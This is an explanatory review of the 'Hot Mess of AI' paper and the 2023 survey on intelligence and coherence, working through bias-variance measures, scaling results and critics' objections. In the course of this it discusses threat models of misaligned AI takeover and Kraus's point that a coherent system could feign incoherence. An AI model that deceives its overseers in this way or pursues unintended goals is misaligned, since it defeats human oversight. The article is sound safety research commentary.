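# Does Scaling Up AI Models Make Their Errors on Hard Tasks Less Erratic?

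## How incoherence is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same exam question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

Developers have made AI models far more accurate, partly by giving them more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models still fail on some tasks. These failures can be repeatable, with the same wrong answer on every attempt, or erratic, with answers that vary between attempts and are sometimes correct. Researchers disagree about which kind dominates as models grow, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it.

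The distinction matters for AI safety because the two kinds of failure suggest different dangers. A system pursuing a goal its makers never intended would go wrong in the same direction each time, while an erratic system would cause something closer to an industrial accident. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. The paper, released in January 2026 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is the best-known attempt to quantify the erratic share of a model's errors, and most of the later dispute is about the resulting number.

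### Bias and variance over repeated attempts

To measure incoherence on exam questions, Hägele and colleagues first collected 30 answers to each question from each model. They drew ten sets of worked examples to place before the question in the prompt, and sampled three answers with each set. The answers could therefore differ because of the random choice of tokens or because of the examples in the prompt.

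With many answers in hand, one can ask how much of the error would survive averaging. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and a model estimates it as 12 on one attempt and 16 on another. The squared errors are 4 and 36, which average to 20. The mean answer is 14, which is off by 4, and the square of that is 16. Each answer also lies 2 away from the mean, which contributes another 4. So 20 = 16 + 4, and the same split works for any set of answers:

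error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains in the model's average answer. Variance is the part that comes from differences among the answers.

Statisticians have used this identity for decades, usually with variance measuring how much a model's predictions change from one training run to another. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal et al., 2018) averages over differently trained versions of a model. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu et al., 2020) treats the training set as a random draw and measures how much the predictions depend on it. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and vary only the sampling and the example prompts.

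This changes what "bias" and "variance" mean. A model might pick up a false belief by accident during training that a retrained copy would not share. The resulting mistake counts as variance in the classical analysis, but as bias in the newer one, because the finished model repeats it on every attempt. The newer definition is the useful one for someone who has to rely on a particular model, but older results about bias and variance in neural networks do not carry over to it.

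The classical formula for classification has a third term, for noise in the data, which Neal and colleagues include. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which amounts to assuming that every official answer is right. If an official answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time will be scored as heavily biased.

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where all of the error is systematic, to 1, where all of it is erratic. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

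### Two models with the same accuracy

An answer to an exam question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The Brier score is the squared distance between that list and the list for the correct answer. A correct answer scores 0. A wrong one scores 2, because one number is too low by 1 and another is too high by 1.

Model A picks the right option 20% of the time and the same wrong option the other 80%. Model B is also right 20% of the time, but spreads its other answers over the three wrong options. Both are wrong on 80% of attempts, so both have an error of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

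| | Right option | Wrong options | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80%, 0%, 0% | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 20% | 30%, 30%, 20% | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Bias is the squared distance between a model's average answer and the correct answer, which here is (1, 0, 0, 0). Model A's average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), so its bias is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and variance makes up the remaining 0.32. Model B's average answer, (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), is closer to the correct one, so less of the same total error is bias.

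For single-letter answers, the Brier variance equals the probability that two independent attempts at the question disagree, which is 32% for Model A and 74% for Model B. This probability doesn't depend on which option is correct. Error-incoherence, in this version, is this probability divided by the error, which is twice the probability that an attempt is wrong. It can therefore change because the spread of answers changed or because accuracy did.

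Summing variance and error across questions before dividing also affects the result. Suppose Model A also answers an easier question, getting it right 90% of the time and choosing the same wrong option the other 10%. The error is 0.2 and the variance 0.18, so the error-incoherence is 0.90. A simple average of the two questions' values would be 0.55. Dividing the summed variance by the summed error gives (0.32 + 0.18) / (1.6 + 0.2), or about 0.28, because the question with more error carries more weight. A question that the model always gets right adds nothing to either sum.

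Error can also be decomposed into bias and variance by counting right and wrong answers instead of measuring distances. Model A's most common answer is wrong, so its bias is 1, and it departs from that answer on 20% of attempts, so its variance is 0.2. Its error rate is 0.8, which is the bias minus the variance, because departing from the wrong answer makes the model more accurate. On the easier question, where the most common answer is right, every departure is a mistake and the variance has to be added. Because variance is subtracted on some questions and added on others, bias and variance no longer sum to the error over a whole exam, and Hägele and colleagues do not compute error-incoherence from this version.

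### The version in the main figures

Most of the paper's main figures use another measure of error, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that an answer assigns to the correct option. It penalizes confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. With cross-entropy, the bias and variance terms are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

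Cross-entropy error does not split cleanly into bias and variance around the ordinary average. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) explains that the mean is the central prediction for squared error, and that other kinds of error need a more general decomposition. For cross-entropy, the central prediction is a normalised geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities for each option, exponentiating the results, and rescaling them to sum to 1. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and this central prediction, and variance is the average divergence between the central prediction and the individual ones.

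For example, a model might answer a two-option question twice, giving the correct option a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.5 on the other. The normalised geometric mean is 0.75, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.7. The average error is 0.399, of which 0.288 is bias and 0.112 is variance (with rounding), so error-incoherence, the share due to variance, is 0.28.

When an answer is a single letter, the chosen option has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, which is a problem because the negative logarithm of 0 is infinite. Hägele and colleagues therefore add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale. The loss for a wrong letter is then about 27.6, the negative natural logarithm of 10⁻¹², and the loss for a right one is almost 0.

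In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) simplified the formulas for this case. The error is roughly 27.6 times the fraction of attempts that miss the correct answer, and the variance is roughly 27.6 times the fraction that differ from the model's most common answer. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so the constant cancels and only the ratio of the two fractions remains. Model A differs from its most common answer on 20% of attempts and misses the correct answer on 80%, so its error-incoherence is 0.25. Model B's two most common wrong answers are tied, which makes this shortcut less exact, and the full formula gives about 0.84.

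The same answers that scored 0.20 and 0.46 under the Brier version score 0.25 and 0.84 under the KL version. B is the more erratic model under both, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which version is used, so values from one can't be compared with values from the other. Hägele and colleagues report qualitatively similar trends with both versions, although Graham and colleagues argue that a flaw in the KL version can produce part of the headline result by itself.

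The answer format also affects how error divides into bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues asked the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for a single letter. For the main results on the commercial models, they asked for a probability on each option instead, so that a model could express doubt within one answer. If a model has no idea which of four options is right and has to name a letter, picking at random makes half of its Brier error variance. If it can state probabilities and answers 25% for each option every time, its error is all bias, even though it is just as ignorant. Hägele and colleagues found qualitatively the same behaviour in both formats, which is somewhat reassuring, but the example shows why "systematic error" need not mean a firmly held wrong belief, let alone a wrong goal.

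Every version of the measure needs a known target. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues use unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program either passes or fails. They average a model's results on each test over 30 runs and compare that average with a pass. Open-ended questions have no known target, so the researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how widely the answers vary. This measures the spread of the answers but not their bias, so it can't be used to calculate error-incoherence.

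### Share, amount, and staying on track

Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise even as a model's answers become less erratic. On Model A's hard question, two attempts disagree 32% of the time and error-incoherence is 0.20, while on its easy question they disagree only 18% of the time but error-incoherence is 0.90. If a larger model answered the hard question the way Model A answers the easy one, it would be more accurate and less erratic, yet its error-incoherence would be more than four times as high. Whenever all the wrong answers to a question fall on one option, the Brier version of error-incoherence for that question equals the model's accuracy.

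Hägele and colleagues chose to measure a share of error because total error falls as models grow, and they wanted to know "what do errors look like, rather than how frequently they occur". Even if a powerful system fails only once in a million attempts, it matters whether the failures are all in the same direction.

Critics thought the choice made the results easy to misread. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 4 February 2026, RobertM (2026) described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is close to 1 because almost all of its error is erratic, but it hardly errs. RobertM asked why anyone should take this as reassurance that such a model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. He added that a broken model which always outputs the same answer counts as extremely coherent.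 Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. On the first case, he maintained that if the few remaining errors are mostly variance, they are less likely to add up to the pursuit of one wrong goal.

His answer holds for the errors that the researchers measured, but "more incoherent" does not necessarily mean "more erratic" in the everyday sense. To tell whether a larger model is more erratic, one has to look at the variance itself or at how often its attempts disagree. Both can fall while the incoherence ratio rises.

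Error-incoherence is measured by comparing outcomes between attempts. It does not measure whether a model forgets its plan or contradicts itself within one long attempt, which is what some readers may take "incoherent" to mean. Two attempts at a programming task could each follow a sensible plan from start to finish and break different tests, which would count as variance. If two attempts instead proceeded without a clear plan for an hour and ended in the same failure, that would count as bias. One commenter under RobertM's post found the paper's premise ridiculous, given how hard AI companies are working to keep models on track over longer tasks. That effort is real, but it is aimed at finishing long tasks, and a model can get better at finishing them while its remaining failures become less alike.

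### The change of name

Early versions of the paper called the ratio just "incoherence". RobertM's main criticism was that this relied on the word's ordinary meaning, which made a finding about the make-up of errors sound like a finding about muddled thinking. Another commenter recalled that a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", complained about researchers who name a new quantity after a familiar human trait and then announce discoveries about the trait.

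One of the paper's authors conceded much of this in a reply under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The author said the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise label. The author also listed two other senses of the word that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. Finally, the author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

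Sohl-Dickstein later wrote that the team had revised the blog post that accompanied the paper. The revision was meant to make clear throughout that the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, which is separate from the total amount of error and from how self-consistent successful attempts are. The heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" became "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and the paper adopted the term "error-incoherence" for the ratio. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference's site defines this narrower term but still describes larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings, where the measurement supports only the claim that a larger share of their error is variance.

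## The 2023 survey on intelligence and coherence

The phrase "hot mess" comes from a blog post that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google Brain, published in March 2023. He was responding to a well-known argument about AI risk. According to that argument, a machine far more intelligent than people, if given a goal slightly different from the one its builders meant, would pursue that goal very effectively at the expense of human interests. In the usual illustration, a paperclip company tells an AI to maximize production, and the AI overthrows governments to make room for factories.

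Sohl-Dickstein thought the argument relied on an untested assumption that a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning it would stick to one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He conjectured instead that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be."

### Why intelligence might bring incoherence

His general reason was that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, because it rules out nearly everything a system could do. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so there is little to rule out. A more intelligent system has many more possible behaviors, so the constraint should be harder to meet.

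He also appealed to experience, pointing out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, change their goals and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehaved, he wrote, they did something poorly conceived and were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own. What they did often depended on small details of the prompt or on the random seed.

Sohl-Dickstein argued that training models to optimize a well-defined objective does not necessarily solve this, because people then use the models for other things. For example, a language model first learns to predict text, but hardly anyone uses it for that. He also argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, usually has no fixed objective, because the algorithms learn from out-of-date data and often train several interacting models at once.

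Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, later put the argument in mathematical terms. A language model is a dynamical system, which moves from state to state as it generates text, and the systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, a system picked at random would never be one of them. But developers don't pick systems at random. Systems that write working software are also vanishingly rare, and training still produces them. The argument shows that coherence takes effort, as Hägele and colleagues say, but not that the effort becomes less successful as models grow.

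A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that developers are already making this effort, because companies want models that get things done and so select for intelligence and coherence together. A highly intelligent model that kept undermining its own work would lose to competitors in the market, and might be selected against earlier, during training.

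### How the survey worked

To test the conjecture, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had PhDs or were pursuing them and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up four lists, which covered well-known machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies, governments and non-profits. The lists contained 60 entities in total.

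Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also drawn up the list of organisms, so there were 14 participants rather than 15. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them. He had each rater do only one of the two sorts so that no one could make the rankings fit a theory about how intelligence and coherence were related.

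The intelligence question asked about capability and told raters to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. The coherence question had three parts:

- How well can the entity's behavior be explained as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function (a scoring of outcomes by how much the entity wants them)?
- How well does its behavior fit a consistent set of goals?
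- To what degree is it *not* a hot mess of self-undermining behavior?

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's positions across raters and plotted average intelligence against average coherence.

### What the raters thought

Higher intelligence ratings went with lower coherence ratings among living creatures (animals and people together), among institutions and among AI models. Sohl-Dickstein presented the results as plots with error bars. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), a point-by-point commentary on the post, Jakub Kraus described the correlation as strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for institutions.

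The raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures they judged equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain the gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. He also warned that comparisons across categories were fragile. At least one rater had placed every organization above every individual human because organizations are made of humans.

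The raters mostly agreed with one another about intelligence, but their coherence rankings "differ wildly", as Sohl-Dickstein put it. He noted that the trend was still larger than the error bars, which makes it unlikely that the trend is just noise from having so few raters. The trend could still come from a mistaken impression that the raters shared, for example that simple things are coherent. Asking different people about intelligence and coherence doesn't rule this out, because both groups can hold the same stereotype.

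Sohl-Dickstein published the anonymized data, and one LessWrong commenter found that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, above an oak tree. On average, the AI models seemed to come below everything else on the list, including ants, so the raters' agreement about intelligence is not very reassuring. The AI category also mixed systems as different as image classifiers, a language model and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It is hard to say what goal an image classifier has. A trend across such a list is not evidence about what happens when a developer makes the same kind of model larger.

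The same commenter thought that the humans, taken alone, did not support the hypothesis very well. This may be partly because the person who listed them was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid. The list therefore included only people of about average intelligence or above, and such a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Still, it is unclear how much of the trend for living creatures comes from comparing people with much simpler organisms.

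A different commenter pointed out another problem with the institutions. People think of notable institutions, and an institution can become notable by being clever or by being focused. If there were 100 institutions, 25 with each combination of clever or not and focused or not, the two traits would be unrelated. But if the 25 that are neither never came to mind, the list would have 50 clever institutions, half of them focused, and 25 less clever ones, all of them focused. The clever ones would look less coherent only because those 25 were left out. The instructions also asked for "well-known" people and "well known" AI models, so selection could have affected those lists too.

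### What "coherent" could mean

The three parts of the coherence question can have different answers for the same entity. Sohl-Dickstein gave a thermostat as an example of something unintelligent but supercoherent. It does well on the first part, because "keep the room at 20 degrees" explains nearly everything it does. But it will keep heating a room with the windows open. One commenter objected that such a simple reaction looks like pursuing a goal only in the setting the device was built for.

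No single simple goal explains the week of a doctor who also raises two children and plays in an orchestra, so a rater might judge her much less coherent than the thermostat. Yet she may be succeeding at all three without undermining any of them. In principle a utility function could cover her work, family and music, but it would be complicated, and a rater who thinks of "a single fixed utility function" probably has something simpler in mind.

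Several critics suspected that the raters had really ranked entities by how simple they are to describe. One wrote that a thirsty oak tree in a box won't pull a lever that dispenses water, but the oak feels coherent because describing it takes a simpler model than describing a rat. Lauro Langosco, another critic, made the same point with a ball rolling down a hill, which physicists can describe as minimizing its potential energy. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a version of this worry in his post, where he wrote that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, and that people may merely understand fewer of the things crows do.

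Other commenters offered less comforting explanations, in which the trend is real. A more intelligent agent has more options, and choosing well from many options is harder than choosing from a few. Its best performance may therefore improve faster than its typical performance, making its failures look more disorganized even though it does better. For example, running the heater with the window open looks like a lapse in a person, because we know the person could have closed the window, but we don't expect a thermostat to close it.

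The survey is fairly convincing evidence that a small group of researchers saw complicated things as less coherent than simple ones, but I would not put much weight on it as evidence about AI.

### A less coherent agent can still prevail

Sohl-Dickstein concluded from the trend that people should worry less about AI posing an existential risk through errors in its goals. Most of the replies criticized this inference rather than the data.

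The pseudonymous writer gwern parodied the post by rewriting it from the point of view of an amoeba. In the parody, amoebas worry that humans might wipe them out, run a survey which finds that humans are less coherent than amoebas, and conclude that they are safe. But people kill amoebas all the time with soap and bleach, often without noticing. Gwern thought arguing about the quality of the ratings was a distraction, because an agent does not have to be more coherent than its victims to harm them. Kraus gave the similar example of the US Congress, which the raters placed among the least coherent organizations. He thought that if Congress had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still use that power effectively.

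The amoeba argument is a little unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who never claimed in the post that incoherent systems are harmless. He expected them to cause a different sort of harm, closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. He also anticipated the main objection. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50, so it is more than five times as effective despite being much less coherent.

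Under Sohl-Dickstein's formula, his conclusion holds only if coherence falls faster than capability rises. The survey's downward trend in coherence cannot show this, because ranks don't measure the distances between entities and raters were told to leave effectiveness out when judging intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged the ambiguity and said that researchers should settle it by measuring effective capability directly. Langosco thought the survey should have asked about capability from the start, in the sense of getting what one wants out in the world, because that is what AI companies are trying to improve.

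Critics also disputed the claim that work on AI risk assumes supercoherence. Kraus doubted that most alignment researchers would accept that description of their work. One LessWrong commenter was already planning for AIs about as messy as humans, at least at first, and another wrote that human levels of coherence would be enough for a takeover. A commenter on Kraus's notes found an incoherent superintelligence more worrying, since it would make alignment harder, and observed that humans decide what happens to trees even though humans, unlike trees, sabotage themselves.

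Sohl-Dickstein had also offered the reassurance that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people. Kraus was skeptical. He asked whether anyone had found DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, obviously incoherent throughout its development, and he pointed out that a clever, coherent system could pretend to be incoherent.

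Sohl-Dickstein seems to have moved somewhat closer to his critics' view. Kraus reports that in later discussions on Twitter he called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible scenario. His post also acknowledged that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent systems used their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. He wrote that intelligence and coherence rising together would then be a useful warning sign.

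### From ratings to measurements

In 2026, Hägele and colleagues plotted the survey results in one of their main figures, beside their experiments on AI models. They reversed the coherence ranks and labelled the result "error-incoherence". This label is inaccurate because the raters saw no tasks, correct answers or repeated attempts, so their rankings don't measure error or variance. Anthropic's blog post about the paper more accurately describes the finding as a subjective judgement that the researchers then tried to test by measurement. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM called it "unserious" to present the survey as a separate line of evidence. He thought it could show at most that coherence, as the raters understood it, has nothing to do with an agent's ability to harm others.

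Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and listed ways to improve on it. Some involved better surveys, with a wider pool of raters and simple questions such as whether an ostrich is smarter than an ant, but he preferred to stop using ratings. For AI models, parameter count or training compute could stand in for intelligence. For coherence, he suggested checking whether a model's performance holds up under small changes to the task or the random seed. He also wrote in a footnote that the conjecture could be framed as a claim that when a superintelligent AI fails to do what people want, most of the deviation will be variance rather than bias. He and his co-authors later started testing that claim by having AI models answer the same exam questions repeatedly.

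## Exam questions sorted by difficulty

Parameter count has an advantage over the survey's intelligence rankings because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Hägele and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for intelligence, but it let them compare models of different sizes with the same architecture. They chose Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All of them can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The largest in the experiment has 32 billion parameters (32B).

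The models took two multiple-choice exams. MMLU covers general knowledge in 57 subjects, and Hägele and colleagues used only 100 questions per subject, 5,700 in total, to save computing. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Each model attempted every question 30 times, giving 171,000 answers per model on MMLU alone.

How much the answers vary depends partly on the sampling settings. Hägele and colleagues used the recommended settings for Qwen3, with a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a cut-off that excludes the least likely ones. A lower temperature would make the attempts more alike, so the absolute level of error-incoherence doesn't mean much. Comparisons between model sizes are more reliable because every size used the same settings.

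Hägele and colleagues checked how many answers per question they needed to estimate bias and variance. They collected 100 answers to each GPQA question from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and recomputed both measures from random samples of those answers. The averages over the whole exam settled at around 30 answers per question, so 30 seem to be enough for those averages. The values for single questions did not necessarily settle, which means the results describe only groups of questions.

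### Sorting by reasoning length

An average over a whole exam would mix questions that even the smallest model answers correctly with questions that the largest gets wrong. To separate them, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, split them into equal-sized groups, and measured every model on the same groups. The "hardest" questions are therefore the ones on which the 32B model reasoned longest.

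The length of one model's reasoning is a reasonable guide to which questions other models find hard. When one Qwen3 model writes a lot on a question, the others tend to as well, and accuracy drops as reasoning gets longer. On GPQA, reasoning lengths also correlate between models from different developers. They match GPQA's human difficulty labels less well, since the models reason for about equally long on the three hardest levels.

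Long reasoning could also be a sign of something other than difficulty. In the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a reader argued that for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the options than a short one can. The reader had a different experiment in mind, but the point also applies to the sorting. If most questions in the hardest group have several defensible options, answers will vary whichever model is tested, which might explain why error-incoherence is high in this group. This wouldn't by itself explain a change with model size, because all the models answer the same questions.

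A more serious problem is that the 32B model is used to sort the questions and is also the largest model compared. A model's errors tend to be more erratic on the questions where it reasons longer. Sorting by the 32B model's reasoning length therefore fills the hardest group with questions on which that model in particular was uncertain, and the easiest group with questions on which it was particularly certain. The smaller models' reasoning lengths only partly match the 32B model's, so the sorting selects less strongly for their uncertainty. This alone would raise the 32B model's error-incoherence on the hardest questions and lower it on the easiest, relative to the smaller models, and Hägele and colleagues report differences in those same directions. The effect may be small, since reasoning lengths correlate across sizes, but sorting the questions with a model from outside the family would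 be a cleaner test.

### What changed with size

Accuracy rose with model size in every group of questions, and it rose fastest on the hardest ones. To see how the make-up of the errors changed, Hägele and colleagues plotted bias and variance separately against the number of parameters. They relied on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. As models grow, their error often falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters, N:

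error ∝ N^(−α)

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has about half the error, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5.

As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups. Variance fell steeply on the easy questions and much more slowly on the hard ones, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence therefore fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. On GPQA, bias also fell at about the same rate in every group, and variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

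Accuracy improved fastest on the questions where variance was slowest to fall. These findings are consistent if "fastest" refers to percentage points, because hard questions leave more room for gains in accuracy, even when the errors on them shrink more slowly in proportion. For example, accuracy on hard questions might rise from 40% to 60%, which adds 20 points and removes a third of the errors. A rise from 90% to 96% on easy questions would add only 6 points but remove 60% of the errors.

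### When the erratic share rises

Suppose that bias and variance each follow their own scaling law:

bias² = b × N^(−β)

variance = v × N^(−ν)

The constants b and v set the starting amounts, and the exponents β and ν set how quickly each one falls. Dividing the second line by the first gives

variance / bias² = (v / b) × N^(β − ν)

Error-incoherence is variance divided by the sum of bias and variance, so it rises whenever the ratio of variance to bias rises. It therefore rises with model size N if variance falls more slowly than bias (ν < β), falls if variance falls faster (ν > β), and stays the same if both fall at the same rate (ν = β). The starting amounts of bias and variance affect the level of error-incoherence but not whether it rises or falls.

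The table below uses invented numbers, with bias² and variance starting out equal and bias² falling with an exponent of 0.3.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ten times larger, ν = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Ten times larger, ν = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The middle row resembles the hardest group. The larger model has about 35% less error, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.61 because bias falls by half while variance falls by only about a fifth. The bottom row resembles an easy group, where bias also falls by half but error-incoherence drops.

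*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) uses the same algebra to track the gap between two error rates as models scale up. It also recommends interpreting the difference between two exponents only if its sign passes a significance test. The test is a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and checks how often the sign changes.

The advice matters here because small differences between exponents are hard to see over the range of model sizes that developers release. The Gemma 3 models discussed below range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. With the invented exponents of 0.3 and 0.1, error-incoherence would rise from 0.50 to 0.66 over that range. If ν were 0.25 instead, it would only reach 0.54. Someone with four model sizes and a few hundred or a thousand questions per group could easily mistake such a trend for a flat line, or the reverse. Yet in a long extrapolation,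 any permanent difference between the exponents, however small, eventually brings error-incoherence close to 0 or close to 1, depending on the sign of the difference.

### Why variance might fall slowly on hard questions

The algebra doesn't explain why variance should fall slowly on hard questions, and Hägele and colleagues write that they did not investigate the mechanism. One possible explanation doesn't require models to become more erratic as they get larger.

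Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option, and successively larger models answer it correctly 20%, 50% and 90% of the time. Under the Brier version of the measure, variance rises from 0.32 to 0.50 and then falls to 0.18, while bias falls from 1.28 to 0.50 to 0.02. Variance peaks in the middle because a model that answers a question correctly half the time is less predictable than one that always fails or always succeeds.

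A group of hard questions probably contains many that the models are only starting to solve. Variance is still rising on some of these while it falls on others, so the total falls slowly. On easy questions, most models are already past the point where variance peaks. If so, the shallow slope reflects the models' current stage of learning, and a stronger family of models would show a steeper slope on the same questions.

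The drop in error-incoherence on easy questions then needs a separate explanation, because in this example a single question's error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy and so rises as the model improves. Error-incoherence can fall across a group of questions even if it doesn't fall on any single question. Suppose there are 1,000 easy questions, 20 of which have a mistake in the answer key. A small model answers each of the other 980 correctly 90% of the time and a large model 99% of the time, with one tempting wrong option per question. Both models always give the true answer to the 20 faulty questions and are marked wrong. Error-incoherence for the group falls from about 0.75 to about 0.33, because the large model makes far fewer erratic mistakes and the faulty questions account for most of its errors.

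The numbers in this example are invented, and real exams also contain questions on which models share a misconception, which would have the same effect. But the example shows that errors on easy questions can become "more systematic" with size without the models developing any new systematic fault. Both halves of the pattern could therefore come from ordinary learning on a mixed set of questions. The measurements are still valid, but this possibility makes them weaker evidence about how a large model's behavior is organized.

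### Gemma 3 and Llama 3

Hägele and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other families of open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Accuracy again improved strongly with size, and the effect of size on error-incoherence again depended on question difficulty. The researchers describe the hardest group as follows.

| Family | Hardest MMLU questions | Hardest GPQA questions |
|---|---|---|
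| Qwen3 | Flat or rising with size, noisy | Tends to rise |
| Gemma 3 | Rises | Tends to rise |
| Llama 3 | The exception: does not rise | Tends to rise |

At best, error-incoherence rises in five of the six cases. If the slopes were noise, with each equally likely to point up or down, five or more would point up about 11% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because all three families answered the same questions, so a quirk in the choice of questions could affect all of them. The agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't make up for the weakness of the individual trends.

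The repeats are also less clean than the original. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are not reasoning models, so Hägele and colleagues had to prompt them to think step by step. On GPQA, this instruction clashed with the examples in the prompt, which gave answers without any reasoning. The models skipped the reasoning too and did worse, so they were tested on GPQA without the examples. Their variance there doesn't include the effect of changing the examples, so its level can't be compared directly with Qwen3's.

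The scoring software also could not read some answers from Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Hägele and colleagues scored each of these as a 25% probability on every option, and they note that this affects the KL and Brier versions differently. Under the Brier version, an unreadable answer has an error of 0.75, over a third of the 2 given to a wrong letter. Under the KL version, its error is about 1.4, roughly a twentieth of the 27.6 given to a wrong letter. If small models give unreadable answers more often, which seems likely, part of the trend with size in these two families could come from formatting. Qwen3 did not have this problem, so its results deserve more weight.

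### Reasoning length and size compared

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether model size or reasoning length better predicts error-incoherence. They fitted a regression to the Qwen3 results on both exams, with the logarithms of size and length as the two predictors, and found that length was much the stronger one. Larger models did not reason for noticeably longer or shorter than smaller ones, so the effect of length did not include an indirect effect of size.

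A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Hägele and colleagues plotted error-incoherence against reasoning length on GPQA for each Qwen3 model. The curves had nearly the same height and slope, although the larger models were more accurate. If size had a strong effect on error-incoherence in either direction, the curves should have differed clearly.

The regression probably understates the importance of model size a little. It fits a single slope for size across all the questions, but size seems to lower error-incoherence on easy questions and perhaps raise it on hard ones, so the effects partly cancel. Reasoning length varies mainly between questions, whereas size varies between models, so the comparison shows that the choice of question matters more than the choice of Qwen3 model.

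Some readers found the effect of difficulty unsurprising. One commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called it trivially obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for consistent misalignment to increase with them. The commenter counted only misalignment as bias, but on an exam bias also includes every question that a model consistently gets wrong out of ignorance, and a harder exam should have more of those. In the experiments with commercial models, both bias and variance were higher on questions with longer reasoning, and variance grew faster. Another commenter agreed that the result was not very surprising, but thought it might be surprising if the erratic share of errors increased with model size. The claim that it does increase led to the argument about how Hägele and colleagues had reported their results.

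### The dispute over the abstract

Hägele and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect of model scale depends on the experiment. They report that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models" and conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

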